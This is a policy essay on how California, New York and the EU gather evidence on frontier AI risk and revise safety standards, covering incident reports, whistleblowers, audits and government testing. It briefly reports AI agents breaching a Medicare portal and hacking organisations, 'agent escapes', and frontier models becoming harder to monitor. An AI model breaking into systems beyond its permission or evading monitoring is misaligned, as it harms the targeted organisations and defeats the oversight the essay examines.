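In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

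It matters whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to report it, because California's reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. A company that monitors its agents badly may discover an incident months late and still report it on time. Incident reporting therefore works well only if developers also have a duty to monitor.

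California probably would not have required a report in this case anyway. Under the definitions in the September 2025 text, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures somebody. A model's deception of its own developer can count without an injury, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A minor intrusion into a health portal would fall outside these definitions unless it involved that kind of deception, but an agency would want to know about such a near miss before a more serious one happened.

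The European Commission heard about other incidents much sooner. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic revealed that Claude models had attacked three organisations during testing. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to begin within days, which may have encouraged them to report early. They may also have expected the news to come out anyway, since the victims knew or would soon find out.

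### The AI Office's first questions

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to seek information that companies have not volunteered. It can examine models, request technical records and question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

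The AI Office called each of its first requests to providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a "simple request for information", but Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were not so simple. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Mätzler's firm represents AI companies in the EU and had found the office very cooperative before August.

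In October the Commission contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again about the hacking incidents. According to Uuk, who cites a report by the news site Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Direct questions remove some of the ambiguity of silence. A company that never mentions a fourth incident may have thought it unimportant, but a company that is asked for a number and answers "three" has made a statement that a victim or an employee could later disprove. A company can also be fined for a poor answer. The answer to the question about monitoring is harder to check because the developers have most of the evidence.

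Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts some research, and these incidents happened during tests, so the Commission may have trouble showing that the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

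In *KI-Angriffe*, a German-language newswire report, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, suggests that companies' warnings about AI may be partly marketing, and adds that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is a reasonable rule for products, but it could discourage disclosure. A developer that expects an honest warning to prevent a launch will word its warnings carefully, and the agency needs honest warnings more than reassurances.

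### Whistleblowers and the OpenAI dismissals

Employees can tell an agency what their company left out of a report. Staff with access to the test results may be the only people who know that a worrying one is missing, so a whistleblower can reveal an omission the agency could not otherwise detect. When enforcement began, the Commission opened a Whistleblower Tool for confidential reports, and Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office.

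California's whistleblower rule protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law's disclosure rules. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The rule does not cover an engineer in another department who notices something alarming, although California's older labour law still protects employees who report violations of law.

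In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said there had been a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

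The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR, the outside evaluator, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was the way it was done. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A developer needs rules about sensitive information, and an evaluator that leaked it would soon lose its access. But METR also needs staff who will tell it when a test doesn't measure what it should, and other employees will probably be more cautious now, whichever account is right.

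California's rule on reports to outsiders might not protect an employee in a case like this, because an evaluator such as METR is neither the attorney general nor a federal authority. The EU's Code has a similar gap. It forbids signatories to retaliate against independent evaluators for testing a model after release or publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, but this protection doesn't cover employees who answer the evaluators' questions.

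### Outside audits

Auditors have an advantage over whistleblowers in that the company has agreed to let them in. Illinois passed the first American state law requiring yearly outside audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency get the full reports, and the public gets redacted summaries.

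The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later California bill, describes what an Illinois audit must contain. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law, explain material deviations, assess internal controls in detail, and disclose any conflicts of interest. Such an audit can reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but is much less likely to reveal that the promised test was poor.

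OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. The trade association TechNet objected that it would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other groups objected more broadly to a California bill on auditors. They called the existing supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent" and wanted professional standards, credentials and penalties for misconduct to come first.

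This objection is a good one if the audit is due next month, but it is weaker if the audit is due in 2028. Few firms will train AI auditors until somebody has to hire them. SB 813 would have a state commission write standards for the audits, and a companion bill would set up a register of auditors.

Anthropic wants outside review to go further than an Illinois audit. In 2024 it thought outside testing should develop gradually, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing and a power to block unsafe models. Under the company's proposal, an independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, use the most capable models and question the developer. It would then publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer's main claims about risk. A draft federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would provide wider access.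 Licensed auditors would check developers twice a year and have access to staff, records and unredacted documents.

A right for auditors to question staff would also help employees in the position Korbak describes. If the law entitled the auditor to an answer, a company would find it harder to treat answering as a breach of trust.

### Government testing

An agency that tests a model can learn things about it that even the developer doesn't know. On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models had broken into the institute's most difficult simulated company network without help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2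 Astra's median cost was $168.

The institute ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. The results therefore show what the models can do in favourable conditions, not how often a criminal using the public version would succeed against a company that defends its network.

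The institute said its findings support OpenAI's own rating of both models' hacking ability as "Critical". This confirmation is useful because Virkkunen suspects that some warnings are marketing, and sceptics had similar doubts about Mythos Preview. An agency can now base a rule on a result that did not come from the seller. It can also take into account the cost of an attack, $168, which almost anyone could afford.

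Governments still need access to models. In spring 2026, OpenAI voluntarily gave the European Commission access to a new model. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about Mythos, reportedly because of the short notice. A Commission spokesperson responded that once the Commission's powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if necessary.

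An agency with access also needs people who can evaluate what it is shown. In the unravelling examples, the agency could understand any result it received, but a real agency that can't tell a good test from a bad one has to trust the developer's description. Verdict reported that a panel of 60 independent experts now supports the AI Office and national authorities, and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has become the office's lead scientific adviser.

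### What should stay secret, and from whom

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers do the same, and a rival could copy an expensive safeguard from a good description of it.

Developers can also be willing to disclose more when the information stays confidential. In the earlier example, a developer that found a 5 kept quiet because publishing would have cost it 2 and saved it only 1.5. If telling the agency in confidence costs only 1, it will report the result. The same reasoning supports keeping California's internal-use summaries confidential, since a company would probably write much less in them if its competitors could read them.

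When only the agency and the developer know the facts, a civil society group that thinks the danger is 5 will be satisfied with a standard of 5, even if the agency has evidence that it is 8. If the agency later softens a draft, the group can't tell whether reassuring evidence or political pressure caused the change. The agency also loses the benefit of a second informed party.

To argue about how strict a standard should be, civil society groups need to know roughly what a model can do, which tests it failed and how many incidents occurred. They can do without most of the details that companies most want to protect, such as the model's design or the exact method of an attack.

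California's compromise is a yearly public report of anonymised, combined data on critical incidents, starting in January 2027. This approach works well for hospitals because there are hundreds of them, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. Any useful detail may therefore identify the company, and removing enough detail to protect it may leave the report almost uninformative. The report does not include the internal-use summaries.

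The EU gives some outsiders closer contact with the regulator. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the AI Office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which has a co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, on its enforcement work, recent incidents and the models' capabilities. The briefing did not include access to the files, but civil society groups negotiating the next text will at least have heard the regulator's view of the facts.

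Under Anthropic's proposal, an evaluator would read the passages a company redacts and state in a published review whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they concealed anything material. A campaign group would still not see those passages, but it could use the review to decide whether to contest the redactions.

The value of such a review depends heavily on what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic would keep intellectual property, national security matters and details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential, and leave evaluators generally free to publish the rest, including criticism of the company's conduct. In their letter on the California auditor bill, the trade associations ask for a duty of confidentiality that also protects "shareholder interests" and other business information. Almost any serious safety failure would hurt shareholders, so an auditor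 bound by that duty might have to withhold the findings that other parties most need.

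## Who may change a standard after it is adopted

Audits, incident reports and government tests will produce most of their evidence after a standard is in force. Whether that evidence changes the standard depends on who can revise it, so the parties have good reason to fight over that power during drafting. California, New York and the EU have each given it to someone different.

### Today's text is tomorrow's fallback

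In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the legislators vote once and the fallback is set outside the game. In practice, an adopted standard usually stays in force until somebody replaces it, so it becomes the fallback in the next round of bargaining. Political scientists call this an endogenous status quo because the players create the fallback themselves.

In the earlier legislature example, the middle legislator's ideal point is 3 and the fallback is 0, so a committee that wants 10 gets 6 if there is only one vote. In a two-vote version, an industry-friendly committee that wants 0 writes the second proposal a year later. If a 6 is in force by then, the middle legislator is 3 points from the ideal and will accept anything down to 0, so the new committee gets 0 and the strict committee's 6 lasts only one year.

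| Standard in the first year | Standard in the second year | Strict committee's dissatisfaction (squared distances from 10, added up) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 116 |
| 5 | 1 | 106 |
| 4 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 98 |

The strict committee could have won 6 in the first year, but it does best by proposing 3, because nobody can then persuade the middle legislator to support a change.

If the strict committee has a chance p of also writing the revision, its best first proposal is a standard of 3 + 7p, up to the 6 that the middle legislator will tolerate. With a 20 percent chance it proposes 4.4, and above about 43 percent it proposes 6. If it were certain to write the revision, it could hold the standard at 6 in both years, and its dissatisfaction would fall from 98 to 32.

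David Baron's *A Dynamic Theory of Collective Goods Programs* (1996) studies a long-running version of this game in which a randomly chosen legislator makes the proposal each round. Policy moves toward what the middle member most prefers and stays there. Tasos Kalandrakis's *A Three-Player Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Game* (2004) finds that when members divide private benefits instead, each new proposer eventually takes the whole benefit, because members who already get nothing are no worse off voting for another division that gives them nothing. Applied to safety standards, the two results suggest that overall strictness could stabilize while exemptions and grace periods keep going to whoever is drafting at the time.

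### When the danger grows and the text stays the same

The legislators in Baron's model have fixed ideal points, but a party that cares about danger will want stricter rules as AI models become more capable. Suppose an agency wants a standard's strictness to equal the danger, and the developer always wants it 1 point lower. The agency sets the standard at 4 when the danger is 4, and the danger then rises by 1 point a year.

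| Years since adoption | Danger | Developer wants | Old standard of 4 misses this by | Revised standard would miss it by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

After one year, the old text is exactly what the developer wants, although nobody has conceded anything. The developer has no reason to mention the new danger until two years have passed, after which it wants a revision too. In general, a developer gains from delay until the danger has grown by twice its bias, so a developer with a bias of 2 would stay quiet for four years.

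The assumption that the developer's bias stays constant is optimistic. If safeguards become more expensive as models become more dangerous, the bias grows too, and the developer may never want a revision.

Model capabilities can also grow suddenly. The AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's newest models had beaten the institute's hardest test network. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had begun releasing about five months earlier, never beat it. An annual review could easily fall just before a jump like that.

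Fixed thresholds cause a different problem, because they can cover too many models and still miss dangerous ones. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross that threshold without being among the most advanced. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code's safety chapter warned about this in July 2025, in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider raising it or adding tests of capability. Better training methods could also produce a dangerous model that stays under the threshold.

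### California's annual recommendations

California's legislators twice considered letting an agency keep such numbers up to date. Under the vetoed SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the definition of a covered model by regulation every year from 2027, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Earlier drafts of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power over that bill's definitions, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) notes. The September amendments removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

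Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The department can't change the definitions itself. The legislature would have to pass a new bill, and a governor content with the current law could veto it and leave that law in force. The recommendations also concern only which developers and models the law covers, so nobody has a standing duty to review whether the 15-day reporting deadline or the narrow list of incidents still makes sense.

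The statute, reproduced on the California Department of Technology's website, directs the department to prefer simple definitions that a company can apply before training, and to aim for ones that parties other than the developer can verify. A listed company's revenue is fairly easy to check, but the computing power used to train an unreleased model is known mostly to its developer. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes, which gives the federal government some influence over the department's advice.

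The statute lists academics, industry, the open-source community and government entities as examples of stakeholders. It does not mention civil society groups, but the department's online form was open to any interested individual until 1 June 2026. The department said it would review only what came through the form, told people not to include confidential information, and reserved the right to publish every answer with the sender's name. These rules are good for open debate, but they leave a developer who knows that dangerous models will soon need far less computing power with no confidential way to say so in this process.

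Still, a recommendation could have some influence, because a legislator who wanted to update the law could copy a workable definition from it. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, likes the law's limited scope, yet its *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on California continuing to update its definition of "frontier".

### New York's rulemaking office

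DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that New York's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the RAISE Act "as needed", while California's responsible agency has no broad rulemaking power. The New York department's new office is called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust).

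DIGIT can make the act's vague phrases precise. For example, developers have to describe "in detail" how they handle their risks, and a rule could specify what counts as detail. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department's guidance already sets quarterly deadlines for summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Under the act's text, as published by the New York State Senate, a developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement. In California, the developer chooses its own reasonable schedule.

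The power to implement a law doesn't normally include the power to rewrite it. The computing threshold and the definition of an incident are in the statute, and a rule that contradicted them would invite a lawsuit. In September, more than three months before the act takes effect, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that the state was considering extensions such as the emergency shutdown mechanisms Hochul had mentioned. The act mainly requires developers to publish, to report and to follow their own frameworks, so a compulsory shutdown mechanism would probably need new legislation. From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report that includes any updates to the law it recommends.

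A rulemaking power is more useful to an agency with its own source of facts. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million, that will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' safety frameworks. If the centre works well, DIGIT won't have to wait for developers to report that the danger has grown.

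The federal government could still override the New York and California laws. DWT considers both prime targets for a challenge under President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Developers that failed to get a weaker law in New York can therefore hope that a federal law or a court ruling will remove the one that passed.

### How the EU can update its Code

The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to keep the Code current through regular reviews, perhaps every two years; continuous guidance; and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission promises a review at least every two years, so the first should come by the summer of 2027. It also says the AI Office may issue guidance and may facilitate formal updates when technology or risks change. The FAQ doesn't provide for emergency updates that bind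 companies at once. Signatories will receive any new text "for their consideration" with an invitation to sign it, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time.

Formal updates therefore need each company's consent again, and what a company will accept depends on what happens if it declines. If it could keep relying on the old text, the developer in the table above would refuse any stricter update after one year. If declining means losing the Code's benefits, the company must comply with the AI Act without them, and the Commission warns that companies outside the Code may get more requests for information and for access to their models. The second outcome is much worse for the company, so the AI Office could ask for a stricter update. The FAQ doesn't specify which outcome would apply, and the Commission would strengthen its position by settling this before it proposes a revision.

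*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company's safety framework to be "at least state-of-the-art", so the requirement becomes stricter without any amendment if testing methods improve. But developers do much of the work that defines the state of the art, and they could keep the requirement from tightening as quickly by keeping their best methods private.

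The European Commission can issue guidance on the Code without the signatories' agreement. On 28 October 2026, the Commission department that includes the AI Office published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The report examines how to interpret companies' duties under the Code to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. It draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and recommends priorities and a detailed checklist. These recommendations don't change the Code's text, but a company whose arrangements look nothing like the checklist may have to explain them to a regulator that can fine it.

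### Who sits on the Signatory Taskforce

Companies can influence this interpretation through the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that the taskforce is open to companies that have signed the Code, and that most have joined. Members discuss how to apply the Code's commitments, consider new research, and may comment on guidance documents. The taskforce meets at least once a year, and members can request extra meetings.

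Civil society groups have no seat on the taskforce. It may choose to gather views from third parties, and its work doesn't replace the AI Office's public consultations, so outsiders can still comment when the office holds one. They can also read the membership list and high-level summaries of the meetings, which exclude commercially confidential matters. This is an improvement on the developer workshops of 2025, but a summary that leaves out who argued for what is hard to use to contradict a developer's claim.

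Companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, have no seat either, whereas any of the 21 companies that the European Commission lists as signatories of the whole Code can join. Early influence over how the AI Office interprets the Code is therefore another benefit of signing. Offering this benefit doesn't make the Code less strict unless the members persuade the Office to interpret it more leniently.

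There is a sensible case for these meetings, since signatories need consistent answers and know where the text is hard to apply. But the meetings can also decide questions as important as those in the original drafting, with fewer people taking part.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Marginal-risk clauses came up at the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026. These clauses, which appear in some developers' safety frameworks, let a developer adjust its own safeguards in view of the risks that rivals' models already pose. Under one such clause, in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks have changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment.

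Under the Code, each signatory defines its own risk tiers, decides what counts as an acceptable risk, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. A signatory can therefore change when it may go ahead by changing its criteria. It must record what it changed and why, and send the AI Office the new version, but it doesn't need approval first. The AI Office can object afterwards, using its powers under the Act.

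The competitive argument for these clauses is fairly strong. If a rival already sells an unguarded model that helps people break into computers, attackers will use that model, so a careful company's safeguards prevent few attacks. The careful company may also lose customers to the rival, and with them money for safety research. Digital Magazin (2026), a German trade publication, similarly argues that a single company can hardly keep stricter standards in a global market without losing market share. The clauses may even discourage carelessness. A company gains less by weakening its safeguards to win customers if its competitors can quickly do the same, just as a shop gains less from cutting prices when its rivals promise to match them.

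But suppose three developers hold themselves to safety standards rated 8, 7 and 4, and the first two have clauses that let them match the laxest rival. Both can then drop to 4, so the least careful company has in effect set the standard for all three. The result could be worse, because companies have to judge each other's safeguards from outside. If each company has such a clause and underestimates its rivals' safeguards by 1 point, one sees the 4 as a 3 and drops to 3, another sees that 3 as a 2 and drops to 2, and the decline continues. The argument for these clauses also assumes that the new model adds little to the danger, which is false if it is more capable than the rival's or reaches many more users.

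The AI Office stressed that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. It didn't prohibit them, so a company can still argue that its circumstances are exceptional.

Published accounts of the meeting differ on what the clauses permit. The first CADE summary describes a company changing its approach to safety because of competitors, while CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) describes one advancing its models' capabilities. Digital Magazin says that a company must document which rival model it is citing and which checks it will still carry out. That would be a good rule, but CADE's summaries mention only "appropriate safeguards". Digital Magazin also says that the AI Office has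 not yet settled on a method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe. Until it does, the company that wants the exception will supply most of the evidence for it.

The Code uses similar reasoning to exempt models weaker than a freely downloadable one from its security requirements, but outsiders can at least check that condition by running the downloadable model and comparing the two. A marginal-risk clause would be safer if outsiders could check its condition too, and if the company needed the AI Office's approval before lowering its safeguards.

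### Flexibility, stability and democratic control

Letting a regulator revise a standard makes sense if the danger changes faster than the legislature can act. Suppose a legislature wants a standard's strictness to equal the danger, which rises by 1 point a year. If it sets the right standard once, the average squared error over four years is 3.5. A regulator that updates the standard every year but always sets it 1.5 points away from what the legislature wants has an average squared error of 2.25, so the legislature should delegate. If the legislature could revise the standard every two years, its error would be 0.5, and it should keep the power. But if the danger rises by 3 points a year, the error with two-year revisions is 4.5, and delegating is better again.

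This comparison favours New York's approach over California's for anything that depends closely on what models can do, but it leaves out several drawbacks of frequent revision. Companies need time to build testing and reporting systems, and frequent changes waste some of that work. An easily revised text can also make agreement harder, because a developer gains little from a lenient text that may not last. The EU avoids that problem by asking companies to sign again, but this gives them a say over every formal update.

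Officials can also use a flexible power to weaken a standard. DIGIT belongs to the governor's administration, and a future governor who wants laxer rules will inherit the same "as needed" power. Legislators can loosen a law too, as the EU's did when they postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, but they have to do it in public and answer to voters. Companies and officials who reinterpret a clause in a taskforce meeting face much less scrutiny.

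A legislature can limit the direction in which a regulator may change a standard, as well as the subjects it may change. New York's act does this for incident reports. The office may accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's only if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter, and it must withdraw that acceptance if the federal standard no longer qualifies. Legislators could write other powers the same way, letting a regulator tighten a test or a deadline quickly in response to new dangers but requiring the legislature to approve any loosening. Developers would reasonably object that duties that turn out to be useless would stay in place, so the legislature would need to review the regulator's changes regularly.
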